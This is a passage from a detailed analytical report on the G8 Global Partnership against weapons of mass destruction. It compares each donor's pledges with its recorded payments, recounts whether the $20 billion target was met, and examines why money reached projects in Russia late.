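Canada paid about C$27 million a year in the first period, C$91 million a year in the second and C$167 million a year in the third. At the third-period rate, its total would have been just under C$1 billion by the end of the decade. Extrapolating from 2005 would have given a total of less than C$300 million.

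The last row has a flaw. GPWG (2010) lists C$650.9 million in expended funds for Canada but only C$623.2 million in committed funds, and a government should not be able to spend more than it has committed. The two columns may cover slightly different periods or projects. Using the lower figure would cut the delivery rate to 62%.

The acceleration followed large funding decisions in the middle of the decade. In July 2006 the Government of Canada (2006) announced over $150 million in new contributions, including $100 million for plants to destroy chemical weapons and $24 million for scrapping three submarines. In June 2009 it announced a further C$180 million. By then it had contributed more than C$100 million to the plant at Shchuch'ye and another C$100 million to one at Kizner.

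The United Kingdom pledged $750 million but paid in pounds. Its entries in GPWG's 2005 annex total £52.8 million. Sterling was worth between about $1.50 and $1.90 during those three years, so Britain had delivered between 11% and 13% of its pledge.

Nearly half of the £52.8 million had not yet reached a project. Britain had paid £25 million into two funds at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends to former communist countries. One was for the Chernobyl reactor. The other, the Northern Dimension Environmental Partnership, was for cleaning up nuclear waste in north-west Russia, and its managers were still choosing projects. Britain had spent the money, but workers in Russia had seen little of it. This may help explain why, in an informal 2005 poll of officials and experts by the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, about 80% saw a significant gap between the pledges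 and the money Russia was receiving.

For 2008 the G7 Research Group wrote that Britain had spent "at least USD4.3 million" and was "very slightly behind schedule". The two statements cannot both be true, because $4.3 million is less than 1% of Britain's pledge and Britain had spent many times that by 2005. The figure may be a misprint for $430 million, which would fit the second statement, since an even pace would have reached about $440 million by spring 2008. Britain would then have delivered 57% of its pledge, but that is a guess.

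Britain's completed projects include an electricity substation for Shchuch'ye, finished on budget and slightly early, and the dismantling of two large missile submarines. It also paid for pontoons to move decommissioned submarines safely, and for boilers and other equipment for a coal-fired power station in Siberia that would let Russia shut down a plutonium reactor.

### France, and how the currency changes the answer

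France pledged €750 million, but in the 2005 annex it listed commitments of up to €172 million and no payments. The largest item was €70 million toward disposing of Russia's surplus weapons plutonium, which France could not spend until a multilateral agreement was in place. Canada had set aside C$65 million for the same purpose and was also waiting for the agreement.

By spring 2008 France had paid about $100 million, according to the G7 Research Group. By 2010 it had paid $135 million, according to a 2011 study by Heyes, Bowen and Chalmers that Akbulut cites. Akbulut gives France's pledge as "$750 million" in one footnote and €750 million in another. The euro figure is correct. The currency changes the share of the pledge that France had paid, so the next table compares the $135 million with the pledge at three exchange rates.

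| Value of a euro | Pledge in dollars | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (mid-2002) | $750 million | 18.0% |
| $1.295 (May 2005) | $971 million | 13.9% |
| $1.47 (average for 2008) | $1,103 million | 12.2% |

The middle row uses Flournoy's conversion from the published U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. The top row gives the rate a reader gets by mistaking euros for dollars, which makes France look a third better than the middle row does.

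None of the three is quite right, because France spent euros and somebody had already converted its payments into dollars. Suppose France paid €100 million of its €750 million pledge in 2008. In euros, that is 13.3% of the pledge. Converting the payment to $147 million while leaving the pledge at its 2002 value of $750 million raises the rate to 19.6%. By the same method, if France had paid €510 million in 2008, it would appear to have paid its full pledge while still owing €240 million.

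Converting both sums at the same rate, or converting neither, avoids this. The $135 million is undated, but if the euro averaged about $1.30 when France paid, France had spent about €104 million, or 14% of its pledge. Even in the most generous row, France had spent less than a fifth of its pledge after nearly 80% of the time had passed.

French money went mainly to north-west Russia. It paid for cleaning up Gremikha, a former submarine base with spent reactor fuel on site, and for refitting a nuclear waste incinerator at the Zvezdochka shipyard. France also helped recover radioactive strontium-powered generators that the Soviet Union had left along its coasts, and contributed to the new shelter at Chernobyl.

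### Italy and Japan

Italy pledged €1 billion and made some of the largest commitments of any donor. By 2005 it had assigned 73% of the pledge, with €360 million for submarines and nuclear waste, €360 million for a chemical weapons plant at Pochep and €12.7 million for a gas pipeline for Shchuch'ye. It had finished only the first stretch of the pipeline, worth €7.7 million, or less than 1% of the pledge. The submarine money was to run until 2013, a year after the pledge ended.

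The G7 Research Group estimated that by spring 2008 Italy had spent around 5% of the €726 million it should have spent by the end of that year, or about €36 million. According to Akbulut, Italy had paid $140 million by 2010. One of Akbulut's footnotes compares this with a pledge of "$1 billion", which gives 14%. In euros, Italy had paid between €95 million and €108 million, depending on the exchange rate when it paid, which is about 10% or 11% of €1 billion.

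Germany eventually funded a plant at Pochep, to which Italy had once allocated half of its commitments. Italian money went instead to a waste treatment facility at Andreeva Bay, another old naval base, and to a ship for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The facility had an estimated cost of €155 million, and Italy promised €71.5 million for the ship in July 2008. Even if Italy paid both amounts in full by 2012, it would have delivered less than a third of its pledge.

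Japan promised the least of the G8 members and was slow to pay. By July 2005 it had finished only one project, which dismantled an attack submarine at the Zvezda shipyard on the Pacific coast and made some improvements to the yard. The project cost ¥794 million ($6.9 million by Wintrol's figure), or 3.5% of the $200 million pledge. Japan was then negotiating to scrap five more submarines. If each cost as much as the first, all six would come to about $41 million, a fifth of the pledge.

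Japan's payments after 2005 are harder to establish. In 2008 the G7 Research Group placed Japan "orders of magnitude" below an even pace but gave no sum. Japan was still working, though. By 2010, according to the G8, it had begun the process of supplying equipment for a reactor compartment store at Razboynik Bay and was moving ahead with repairs and equipment for a nuclear research institute in Kharkov, Ukraine. Akbulut also lists workshops on the chemical weapons treaty in Iraq, Cambodia and the Philippines. Workshops cost little, and Japan would have needed several projects the size of the submarine programme to get near $200 million.

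### The European Union and the smaller donors

The European Union pledged €1 billion through its central budget. In the 2005 annex it reported spending €282 million, or 28% of its pledge, which was close to an even pace and far higher than Germany's or Canada's share at that date.

Unlike theirs, the EU's figure apparently counts some money as expended once it was under contract, so the EU had paid less than 28%. It had committed €40 million to the Northern Dimension fund and noted that half was under contract and that work had not started, but it entered exactly half, €20 million, as expended. Its entries for weapons scientists (half of €125 million), plutonium studies (80% of €6 million) and border controls also match the share under contract. The chemical weapons line includes €8 million that the EU had committed in 2000 and 2001, before the partnership existed.

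Of the €282 million, €156 million went to making civilian nuclear power stations safer, with more of that for Ukraine than for Russia. By spring 2008 the EU had reached €635 million, or 64% of its €1 billion pledge, and was ahead of schedule. That figure is also too high if the EU was still counting contracts, but at the same rate it would have passed €1 billion before mid-2012.

As a group, donors outside the G8 paid a larger share of their pledges than most G8 members did. Akbulut, again using Heyes, Bowen and Chalmers, puts their combined spending at $375 million by 2010. That is 160% of the $234 million in pledges on Flournoy's 2005 list, which leaves out some countries that joined around that time. Adding Denmark's pledge of €17.2 million and South Korea's planned $2.8 million lowers the rate to about 145%, and the rising euro accounts for some of the remaining excess over 100%.

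Individual records for these countries are incomplete, but several paid quickly. By June 2005 Norway had spent €35 million of its €100 million, partly on scrapping two submarines and removing 65 radioactive generators from the Arctic coast. Switzerland had spent about CHF6 million of CHF15 million. Finland, which had given itself until 2014, had spent €7.9 million of €15 million. Denmark had committed slightly more than it pledged but left the column for payments blank.

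Australia is the simplest case. It promised A$10 million toward Japan's programme to dismantle submarines and had paid nothing by June 2006, when the work had yet to begin, according to the annex that the G8 (2006) published at its St Petersburg summit. GPWG's 2010 annex lists the submarine as dismantled and Australia's contribution as fully paid. Australia paid the whole sum in one payment or a few at most, so a yearly delivery rate would have been almost no help in predicting whether it would pay in full.

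Australia was piggybacking, which means paying into a project that a larger donor already runs. Most small donors did the same with at least part of their money. They did not need a separate agreement with Russia, and the arrangement suited countries with little to give. The Czech Republic, for example, paid about $150,000 for equipment to supply power to Shchuch'ye, a plant that fifteen donors helped to fund.

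### The University of Toronto's scores for 2008

Officials acknowledged fairly openly that payments lagged behind pledges. In July 2008 the G8 called for more progress in "turning initial pledges into projects and activities" (G8 2008), and it repeated the point almost word for word in its 2009 report. Neither passage named the members that were behind.

The G7 Research Group did name them. It took one sentence from the 2008 summit, in which the leaders declared themselves "determined to accomplish priority projects" under the partnership, and scored each member +1, 0 or −1 for what it did over the following year. A member earned +1 if it kept its funding in line with previous years and continued to support its projects. It received 0 if it paid substantially less than a "minimum funding formula" required, or if it kept paying but joined no new projects. The formula assumed that each member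 would pay its pledge evenly over the decade. A member received −1 if it provided no new funds and joined no new programmes. The table sets each score beside the payments to spring 2008.

| Member | Score | Funds expended | Delivery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +1 | over $2 billion | over 100% |
| United States | +1 | about $5 billion | 50% |
| Canada | +1 | C$400 million (November) | 40% |
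| Germany | +1 | "less than" $1 billion | unclear |
| United Kingdom | +1 | $4.3 million, evidently an error | unclear |
| European Union | 0 | €635 million | 64% |
| Italy | 0 | about €36 million | 4% |
| France | −1 | about $100 million | about 10% |
| Japan | −1 | no sum given | unclear |

The average score is +0.33, but the scores do not track payments closely. The European Union had delivered 64% of its pledge and Canada 40%, yet the EU scored lower because the analysts found no new EU projects that year. They also put Canada "on track" under the formula, although in assessing Italy they calculated that a member should have paid 72.6% of its pledge by the end of 2008. By that standard, Canada was more than C$300 million behind. Different analysts judged different countries, which may be why they applied the threshold unevenly.

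The analysts seem to have scored France and Japan lower than the written rule allows. A −1 was meant for members that provided no new money, but the analysts gave it to both countries for falling behind the formula and starting nothing new. France was still taking part in several projects, so on a strict reading it belonged at 0 with Italy, which had paid a smaller share of its pledge but had announced a new ship.

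The scores show which governments were active in 2008 and 2009, but the payment figures that the analysts copied from the Working Group's annex are better evidence on the ten-year pledge.

### Who met the pledge

Most of the latest figures in the final table come from 2008 or 2010, so a verdict on 2012 also depends on how fast each donor was paying. Akbulut names France and Italy as members that had not lived up to their commitments. He finished his paper after the deadline, in the second half of 2012, and made minor updates before publishing it. "Incomplete" marks donors whose final payments are unknown and could change the verdict.

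| Donor | Pledge | Early delivery rate | Latest delivery rate | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $2 billion | 42% (June 2004) | over 100% (2008) | Exceeded | Sufficient |
| Donors outside the G8, together | about $260 million | not known | about 145% (2010) | Exceeded | Incomplete: some pledges missing |
| Australia (also counted above) | A$10 million | 0% (June 2006) | 100% (by 2010) | Met | Sufficient |
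| United States | $10 billion | at least 13% (September 2004) | 50% (2008) | Probably met | Incomplete |
| European Union | €1 billion | 28% (June 2005) | 64% (2008) | Probably met | Incomplete: may count contracts |
| Canada | C$1 billion | 8% (May 2005) | 65% (May 2010) | Met or narrowly missed | Incomplete |
| Germany | €1.5 billion | 10% (December 2004) | no usable figure | Unknown | Incomplete |
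| United Kingdom | $750 million | 11–13% (mid-2005) | perhaps 57% (2008) | Unknown | Incomplete |
| France | €750 million | about 10% (2008) | about 14% (2010) | Missed | Sufficient |
| Italy | €1 billion | 4% (2008) | 10–11% (2010) | Missed | Sufficient |
| Japan | $200 million | 3.5% (July 2005) | no usable figure | Probably missed | Incomplete |

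## Deciding whether the $20 billion was reached

The American government said that the partners had reached $20 billion. The U.S. State Department's *Global Partnership 2012* (2012) reported that they had "allocated about $21 billion worldwide" a few months before the ten years ended. In April 2012 Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, put the total at $22 billion and said the partners had exceeded their 2002 target. Both totals are so little above $20 billion that whether the partners reached it depends on what the totals include.

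### Two totals from one department

The State Department did not break down its $21 billion figure by country or year, or say whether it includes what Russia spent on its own weapons. The department described the money as "allocated," which is closer to committed than to spent. Akbulut goes further, citing the department for the claim that the partners had spent $21 billion by 2012.

The $22 billion does refer to spending. Countryman mentioned the figure in passing in *Controlling Proliferation*, an Arms Control Today interview by Davenport, Horner and Kimball (2012), and nobody asked how he had arrived at it. Alan Heyes, who managed British projects in the former Soviet Union until 2008 and led the 2011 study that Akbulut relies on, also wrote that the partnership had spent around $22 billion. But he cites the Countryman interview as his source in the Arms Control Association's *The Global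 Partnership on WMD* (2013), so his figure is not an independent count.

All of these figures therefore originally come from the State Department. They may differ only because of rounding, or because Countryman included a few more months. A full list of payments would settle the matter, but Akbulut found that the G8 had published no activity report after its 2012 summit.

### What governments could count

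One senior official told Heyes that, strictly speaking, there were no partnership projects. Governments and international organisations ran their own projects and declared them to the partnership. The total is the sum of these declarations, so it depends on what the rules let each government declare.

The widest rule comes from the 2002 statement, in which the G8 leaders included "all funds disbursed or released after its announcement". This rule goes by the date of payment, so a government that approved a project in 1999 and paid for it in 2003 could count the whole payment. Some governments went further and counted payments from before the summit. In the lists collected in GPWG (2007), €7.0 million of Denmark's €18.3 million dates from 2000 and 2001, and Belgium entered about €680,000 from 1999 to 2001.

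The same rule let governments count existing programmes. The leaders defined "new or expanded" projects as those they would start or enhance because of the partnership, which seems to exclude projects that carried on as before. But the next sentence, about funds, has no such condition. Washington was therefore free to count its older programmes, and Butler named Nunn-Lugar, the Pentagon's programme from the 1990s, among those the partners would enhance.

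Additionality is the question of whether money counted toward a pledge is new or would have been spent anyway. Canada's money was nearly all new. Canada had contributed about C$5.35 million to the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye before the partnership, and more than C$100 million by 2009. The European Union's record is much less clear. Of the €502 million it reported as spent by 2007, €445 million (89%) went through Tacis, an aid programme for former Soviet states that was already paying for nuclear safety before 2002. Some of that may have been new money, but the EU did not separate new from old. Some officials who ran threat reduction programmes told Heyes that the partnership had not influenced their own country's work at all. He interviewed about 30 officials anonymously and did not say how many took this view or which countries they came from.

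Russia was the only member to count work it did at home. The United States was destroying its own chemical weapons under the same treaty, and Britain had old nuclear submarines to scrap, but neither reported those costs. The argument for counting Russia's money is that Russia was a G8 member and made the pledge with the others. The G8's 2010 report also credited progress on chemical weapons to "funding from Russia and other GP partners". The argument against is that the 2002 statement left Russia with "primary responsibility" for its own obligations, so Russia had to destroy the weapons with or without the partnership.

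Observers disagreed from the start about whether Russia's money counted toward the $20 billion. Butler's list of matching donors included Russia, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, assigned the matching half to "the other original G-7 nations". In the early years, Moscow and Washington both argued that Russia's money should not count.

Governments added projects outside the former Soviet Union late, and partly after the fact. The leaders agreed to work worldwide in 2008, and the partnership's annex first listed such projects in 2009, according to *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership* (2010) by Bonnie Jenkins, who was the State Department's coordinator for threat reduction. In 2010 the United States reported about $1.7 billion for 2002 to 2009 in countries such as Iraq, Libya and Indonesia, much of which predated the leaders' decision. The 2002 statement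 allowed other countries to become recipients if they accepted its guidelines, but by 2010 only Ukraine had joined as one.

Each state also reported in its own format, and the choices affected the totals:

- Denmark's database recorded commitments but no payments, so Danish officials assumed that they had spent everything they had committed.
- France reported money "contracted or appropriated" where other countries reported money spent.
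- Canada included C$10.0 million of operational and indirect costs in its C$288.4 million.
- The EU counted €68 million in commitments from a programme that it had not yet formally adopted.
- Belgium's total is exactly €600,000 more than the sum of its projects.

These sums are small beside $20 billion, but nearly all of them push the total up, and nobody had the job of correcting them.

Finally, the partners did not adjust for inflation or exchange rates. American consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2002 and 2012, so a payment in 2012 bought much less than a payment of the same size in 2002. The dollar also fell, which made European payments look larger when converted to dollars.

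### Whether the $21 billion includes Russia

Wintrol reported that in June 2005 the donors estimated pledges were $3 billion short of $20 billion, so their estimate, like Flournoy's, must have left Russia out. By 2010 the G8 was describing Russia as one of the funders, and Heyes lists it among the contributors in 2013. Akbulut assumes, without testing this, that extra Russian money produced the surplus.

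One test is to estimate the most that everyone else could have paid by mid-2012. The table below is deliberately generous, crediting most donors with their whole pledge, whatever their record, and converting at US$1.40 to the euro and US$1 to the Canadian dollar.

| Donor | Most it could have paid | How the figure is reached |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $12.0 billion | $5.0 billion by spring 2008, then $1 billion a year, plus $2.8 billion outside the former Soviet Union |
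| Germany | $2.1 billion | Whole pledge |
| European Union | $1.4 billion | Whole pledge |
| Canada | $1.0 billion | Whole pledge |
| United Kingdom | $0.75 billion | Whole pledge |
| France and Italy | $0.55 billion | Twice what they had paid by 2010 |
| Donors outside the G8 | $0.4 billion | Slightly more than they had paid by 2010 |
| Japan | $0.2 billion | Whole pledge |
| Total without Russia | $18.4 billion | |

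The American line uses two annual rates from Jenkins, $1 billion spent in the former Soviet Union and another $450 million allocated elsewhere. The $2.8 billion is the $1.7 billion reported up to 2009 plus two and a half years at $450 million a year.

If the partners spent $21 billion, at least $2.6 billion of it must have come from Russia, which is more than Russia had pledged. For Countryman's $22 billion, the minimum is $3.6 billion. These minimums could be too high, depending on what "allocated" means. If France and Italy had assigned their entire pledges to projects, the ceiling on spending by partners other than Russia would rise to $20.3 billion, which is close to the State Department's figure. But every other donor would also have had to commit its full pledge, and France had committed less than a quarter of its pledge by 2005, so the $21 billion almost certainly includes Russian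 money.

The amount of Russian spending in the State Department's total is less clear. Russia's entries in the 2010 annex come to $5.6 billion for the decade, some of it still only planned then. The recounts below subtract the full $5.6 billion. If the State Department counted less than that, the total without Russia would be higher, but it could not exceed $18.4 billion if the money was actually spent.

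### Recounting the total

Each row of the next table changes one rule and leaves the others alone, except for the last row, which combines two changes.

| Rule | Change | From $21 billion | From $22 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | None | $21.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Without American projects outside the former Soviet Union | − $1.7 billion | $19.3 billion | $20.3 billion |
| In 2002 dollars | × 0.884 | $18.6 billion | $19.4 billion |
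| Without Russia's own spending | − $5.6 billion | $15.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Without the American baseline | − $10 billion | $11.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Without Russia's spending or the American baseline | − $15.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.4 billion |

Any one of these changes would bring the State Department's $21 billion total below $20 billion. Countryman's total would still reach $20 billion if the only change were to leave out the American projects elsewhere. But that row subtracts only the $1.7 billion reported up to 2009. Subtracting another $1.1 billion for the remaining years, at Jenkins's rate, would bring Countryman's total below $20 billion too.

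The inflation adjustment assumes that prices rose by 2.5% a year and that the partners spent at an even pace. On those assumptions, the average dollar was paid out five years after the summit, when it was worth 1 ÷ 1.025⁵, or 0.884, of a 2002 dollar. To match $20 billion in 2002 dollars, the partners would have had to spend about $22.6 billion. Several donors paid late, so the real value was probably a little lower than the table shows. Adjusting for inflation is a stricter standard than the G8 set itself, because the leaders pledged a sum in ordinary dollars, and governments seldom index such pledges.

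Leaving out Russia is the rule that the donors themselves followed in 2005. By that rule they reached about 77% of the target.

The American baseline is the roughly $1 billion a year the United States was already spending before Kananaskis. Over ten years it equals the whole American pledge, so if the United States paid $12 billion, only $2 billion of that was new. Keeping the 2002 budget at its real value would have taken about $11.3 billion over the decade, which reduces the new money to about $0.7 billion. Paying exactly $10 billion would have meant cutting spending by more than a tenth in real terms.

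The baseline is a guess about what would have happened without the pledge, and $1 billion a year may be too high. Bush's first budget had proposed cutting the Pentagon and Energy Department programmes by a combined $140 million or so. If cuts of that size had been made and kept, the ten-year baseline would have been about $8.6 billion, and the total above the baseline would rise from $11.0 billion to $12.4 billion. The pledge may have protected the American programmes from further cuts, which would have helped the recipients but isn't included in a count of new money.

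The last row of the table gives the closest estimate of what the partnership added, $5.4 billion to $6.4 billion. It is still slightly too high, because the other G7 members had been giving up to $100 million a year before 2002, and continuing at that rate would account for as much as $1 billion of it.

### How much of the money reached Russia

All of these counts measure what governments assigned or paid, not what reached the shipyards and destruction plants. People who worked on the partnership suspected early on that much less arrived. In the PIR Center's informal 2005 poll, which Wintrol described, about 80% of the officials and non-governmental experts saw a significant gap of this kind. Asked whether the partners had successfully realised the $20 billion as a "floor" and not a "ceiling", 75% said no.

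The poll is weak evidence. Wintrol does not say how many people responded, how the PIR Center chose them or how many were Russian. Respondents could also hardly have answered the question about the floor differently, because only three of the ten years had passed and nobody could have claimed that the partners had already raised $20 billion. The answers on the gap are more informative, since respondents who handled the projects could see what was arriving. But these answers describe 2005, when most donors had barely started paying, and can't show whether the gap closed later.

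Russia still appears to have counted less aid than the donors did. It put foreign help with chemical weapons at about $600 million by January 2009. By 2006 the United States alone had earmarked $540 million for destroying the nerve agents at Shchuch'ye and nearby, according to Wintrol. Germany's grants to three plants came to almost €220 million, and Canada had contributed more than C$200 million by mid-2009. Those three donors' figures add up to about $1 billion. Some of their money had not yet been spent, and the two sides may have valued equipment and foreign contractors' fees differently, so the $400 million difference does not mean that money was lost or stolen. But donors' records were evidently a poor guide to what Russia believed it had received.

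### Whether the G8 kept its promise

Countryman thought the partners had exceeded the target, and Akbulut calls it obvious that they had met the $20 billion in total. Because the pledge said "up to" $20 billion, any smaller sum would also have satisfied it, so its wording doesn't help decide whether they are right.

A better defence is that the G8 published its counting rules on the same day as the pledge. Anyone who read them in 2002 could see that old American programmes would count and that the leaders had not promised new money, so it is a little unfair to demand new money from them ten years later. By those rules the partners probably did reach $20 billion, provided that the State Department's total is right and that the money it called "allocated" was eventually spent. For both, we rely on the department's word, and its government was chairing the partnership at the time.

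The case against concerns the second $10 billion, which America's partners were supposed to provide. If the United States accounts for $10 billion of the $21 billion, everyone else contributed $11 billion, but $5.6 billion of that was Russia paying to deal with its own weapons. The other donors then gave $5.4 billion, or $3.4 billion if the United States in fact spent $12 billion. The latest payments on record for these donors, mostly from between 2008 and 2010, add up to about $3.3 billion, so a final figure between $3.4 billion and $5.4 billion is plausible. That is roughly a third to a half of their $10 billion share under "10 plus 10". When Davenport and colleagues put it to Countryman that members had missed some of their pledges, he did not dispute it, and replied that governments should set ambitious agendas and be realistic about resources from year to year.

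Russia's supporters can answer that Washington wanted Russia to spend its own money. John Wolf of the State Department pointed out in August 2002 that Russia was much richer than it had been in 1998, with more than $50 billion in the bank, and that its own financial contribution mattered. Someone who cares mainly about getting rid of nerve gas and old reactors has little reason to mind who paid, and by that standard Russia's extra billions were good news.

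They don't, however, resolve Congress's original complaint that rich allies were leaving the cost to the United States. The allies fell short regardless of the State Department's arithmetic. By 2005 the other G7 members, the European Union and the smaller donors had pledged only about $7 billion in total, so they would have missed their $10 billion even if all of them had paid in full.

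## Finding out why the money came late

The latest figures for the partners other than the United States and Russia add up to about a third of the $10 billion they were supposed to raise. Money can be held up at any point between a summit pledge and the payment of an invoice, as a small British programme to make nuclear power stations safer in the former Soviet Union shows. By mid-2005, according to GPWG's annex for that year, British officials had processed more than 250 proposals, approved 119 and signed 58 contracts worth about £7.7 million. They had committed £16.9 million and paid £4.3 million, about a quarter of it. Some of that gap is normal, because governments pay contractors as the work advances. France and Italy, however, had hundreds of millions of euros held up at a much earlier stage, before anyone could sign a contract.

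### From pledge to invoice

A payment had to pass through seven steps, and each left some trace that an outsider could check.

| Step | What usually stopped the money | Where an outsider could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | No timetable, so no government was ever formally late | Pledge totals in the G8's yearly reports |
| Budget vote | Parliaments voted funds for short periods and attached conditions | Budget laws |
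| Legal agreement | Disputes over tax, liability and access, then slow ratification | Dates of signature and ratification |
| Choice of project | Donor and recipient wanted different things | Pledges with no project beside them |
| Contract | Few qualified bidders, high prices | Cancelled or repeated tenders |
| Work | Customs, permits, visas, late power and water supplies | Share of the work finished, compared with the schedule |
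| Invoice | Unfinished milestones | Funds committed but not expended |

A ministry can't spend a pledge until parliament votes the money. Congress attached six conditions to its money for Russia's chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye. *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists them. The defense secretary had to certify, among other things, that Russia was allocating at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons and had a practical plan for its nerve agents. He also had to certify that other countries had shown a commitment to paying for the plant's infrastructure. This condition held up American money until the allies committed theirs, but the allies had little reason to build a railway and power lines for a plant that the Americans might never finish.

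Negotiating legal agreements delayed new donors more than anything else. President Putin had promised at Kananaskis, according to Butler, to give every contributor the privileges that American programmes already had, but each donor still had to negotiate them. France wanted to improve safety at the Kalinin nuclear power station, at an estimated cost of €30 million, but could commit only €1 million until Russia agreed to a tax exemption. On 5 November 2003, Italy signed two agreements covering €720 million, one on submarines and the other on a chemical weapons plant. Twenty months later, the Italian Senate was still considering the first, and officials were still adjusting the text of the second.

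On the Russian side, a draft agreement had to pass through several ministries and then, often, the Duma, the lower house of parliament. Flournoy told Congress that a reorganisation of the Russian government had complicated the talks further, at a time when more than a dozen foreign governments and organisations were sending aid. Experienced donors also had trouble when agreements expired. The US Energy Department's programme to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities started no new projects there after the agreement behind it lapsed in September 2003.

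Some governments also had no one to run a programme. Canada had almost no threat reduction work in 2002. Three years later it had a legal framework with Russia, a staff and payments in several areas, and Flournoy singled it out for praise. If three years was fast, a newcomer could expect to spend nearly a third of the decade setting up before it paid out much. Flournoy attributed the delays in Italy and France to weak national leadership, slow negotiations and cumbersome ratification at home.

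Access was hardest to arrange at the secret sites where the work mattered most for security. Donors needed to inspect what they had paid for, and Russia did not want foreigners near its warheads. After September 2001 the United States decided to finish its security upgrades at Russian nuclear sites by 2008 instead of 2011. But the sites it upgraded in the next two years held less material than those it had upgraded before the attacks, because the two governments could not agree on access. Akbulut, who takes this from the Russian analysts Kobyakov and Orlov, adds that money meant for the upgrades went to other programmes, which a reader of the accounts might not have noticed.

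The financial crisis came too late to explain most of the delay. France and Italy were already far behind by the spring of 2008, and Canada paid faster than ever over the next two years. However, budget worries were one reason Germany was reluctant to extend the partnership in 2010, and Akbulut expected Europe's debt problems to make governments less willing to pay after 2012.

### The quarrel over priorities

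Russia put chemical weapons and old submarines first because it worried about the environmental damage they could do and had a treaty deadline for destroying the chemical weapons. Many Western donors would have preferred to secure biological and nuclear sites and retrain weapons scientists, according to Wintrol. Russia also resisted when donors tried to move money to other former Soviet republics or out of the region. The Working Group decided by consensus, so Russia could block any change it disliked.

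The two sides also disagreed about which chemical weapons to destroy first. The treaty measured progress by weight, and Russia had to destroy 20% of its stockpile by April 2007, so it preferred to start with large bombs and warheads. The United States was putting all its aid for destroying Russian chemical weapons into the plant at Shchuch'ye, where the shells were small, and GAO considered small munitions a particular risk for theft.

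The disagreement with Russia explains where the money went better than it explains why it came late. Italy had assigned €720 million to the two areas Russia preferred and still could not spend it. The disagreement did delay work that Russia was unenthusiastic about, such as warhead security, because Russia could slow a project by withholding access.

### Shchuch'ye: three years lost

The United States agreed in 1992 to help destroy Russia's chemical weapons. It later agreed to design, build and equip a plant near Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia, to destroy about 14% of the stockpile. The plant was also meant to demonstrate a method that Russia could use at other depots. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that by early 1999 the project had slipped 18 months since October 1997. Russia had been slow to describe the weapons that the plant would have to handle. At that point, the Pentagon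 expected to spend $750 million and have the plant running in 2006.

Construction was due to begin in March 2001, but Congress froze the money for two years and work started in March 2003. Russia caused the next delay. It had accepted the principle of tax-free aid, but early in 2004 the government dissolved the office that approved exemptions from value-added tax, and for more than six months no agency could sign them. All equipment shipped from the United States stopped moving, which delayed the project by three months.

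Then the main Russian subcontractor, Magnitostroy, went bankrupt. A senior executive had embezzled millions of dollars from it in 2003, and by 2005 it could not pay enough workers. GAO's inspectors visited in November 2005, when the control building was due to be complete, and found it 36% built. Magnitostroy was one of only three companies on the Russian government's approved list that could take on large jobs. The American contractor, Parsons, needed one of them to finish Building 101, where workers would drain the shells and neutralise the nerve agent.

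Of the two remaining companies, one withdrew in December 2005. The other, Spetzstroy, bid $310 million for a job the Pentagon had budgeted for at $71 million. An independent analysis supported Parsons's original estimate of $56 million, less than a fifth of the bid. Parsons asked the Russian government for help, failed to bring the price down and cancelled the tender on 2 March 2006. While Parsons waited to award the contract, it was spending over $3 million a month on salaries, rent and transport.

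By then the Pentagon put the total cost at $1.039 billion and expected the plant to start in 2009, three years later than planned. The congressional freeze alone had lasted two years. The causes overlap, so the delay can only be roughly divided among them, but most of it seems to have originated in Washington.

Delay also made the Russians lose interest. With Shchuch'ye late, they began destroying weapons at other sites to meet the treaty's deadlines. In 2005 British officials noticed that Russia appeared to be moving money from the plant's infrastructure to those other sites. When GAO visited that November, Russia had installed one of the three power lines the plant needed. Russia's decision to use other sites, which the American delay had encouraged, now put the Americans at risk of further delay.

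An outsider could have followed much of this in budget laws and audit reports. Even the Pentagon had incomplete information. It had set aside $6.7 million for a system to track cost and progress, but GAO found that the contractor's reports for September 2005 to January 2006 left out almost $29 million of actual costs.

### Mayak: paid for and empty

The store at Mayak was meant to hold plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, but Russia was still leaving it empty three years after the handover. In 1996, with the building under construction, GAO estimated that it would cost the United States at least $185 million. It warned that the two governments had not agreed on how the Pentagon would observe Russia's use of the store. In 1999, negotiators had a draft agreement but had not concluded it. The Americans wanted assurance that the plutonium was secure and would never go back into weapons.

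They handed the store over in 2003 without settling the question. It was designed to hold 50 tons of plutonium and 200 tons of highly enriched uranium. That year Russia's atomic energy minister, Aleksandr Rumyantsev, announced that the country would store 25 tons of plutonium there and no uranium, a tenth of the planned weight. In 2005 the Pentagon was still paying for negotiations over monitoring.

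The payments here were on time, but the Americans finished the building before they had settled inspections, so they could no longer hold back money to get the access they wanted. They might have done better to settle inspections before construction began, although Russia could then have refused and there would have been no store at all.

The Pentagon had similar trouble elsewhere. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) describes two failed projects in Russia that together cost almost $200 million, including a rocket-fuel disposal plant that Russia never used. After those failures the Pentagon tightened its controls over the programme.

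### Plutonium: who pays for an accident

The 2000 agreement between the United States and Russia to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium did not settle who would be liable for an accident. A separate technical agreement from 1998 had covered liability, but it expired in 2003.

The governments could not agree on a replacement. Washington wanted complete protection for American personnel, with Russia bearing every claim. Russia accepted most of that but wanted an exception for harm that a foreign government or its contractor had caused deliberately. European donors had largely accepted Russia's terms for other work. But for the plutonium project, the other partners also wanted stronger protection than they had accepted for cleaning up nuclear waste.

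American officials were probably thinking more about the next negotiation than about the exception itself, which seems minor because no government planned to cause a nuclear accident deliberately. The umbrella agreement that protected the Pentagon's whole programme was due to expire in June 2006, and Russia could have demanded the same exception in the talks to renew it.

The quarrel between two governments stopped a $2 billion project and left about $140 million from Canada and France unspent. The United States had spent $62 million on the project by September 2004 and had committed a total of $158 million by September 2005.

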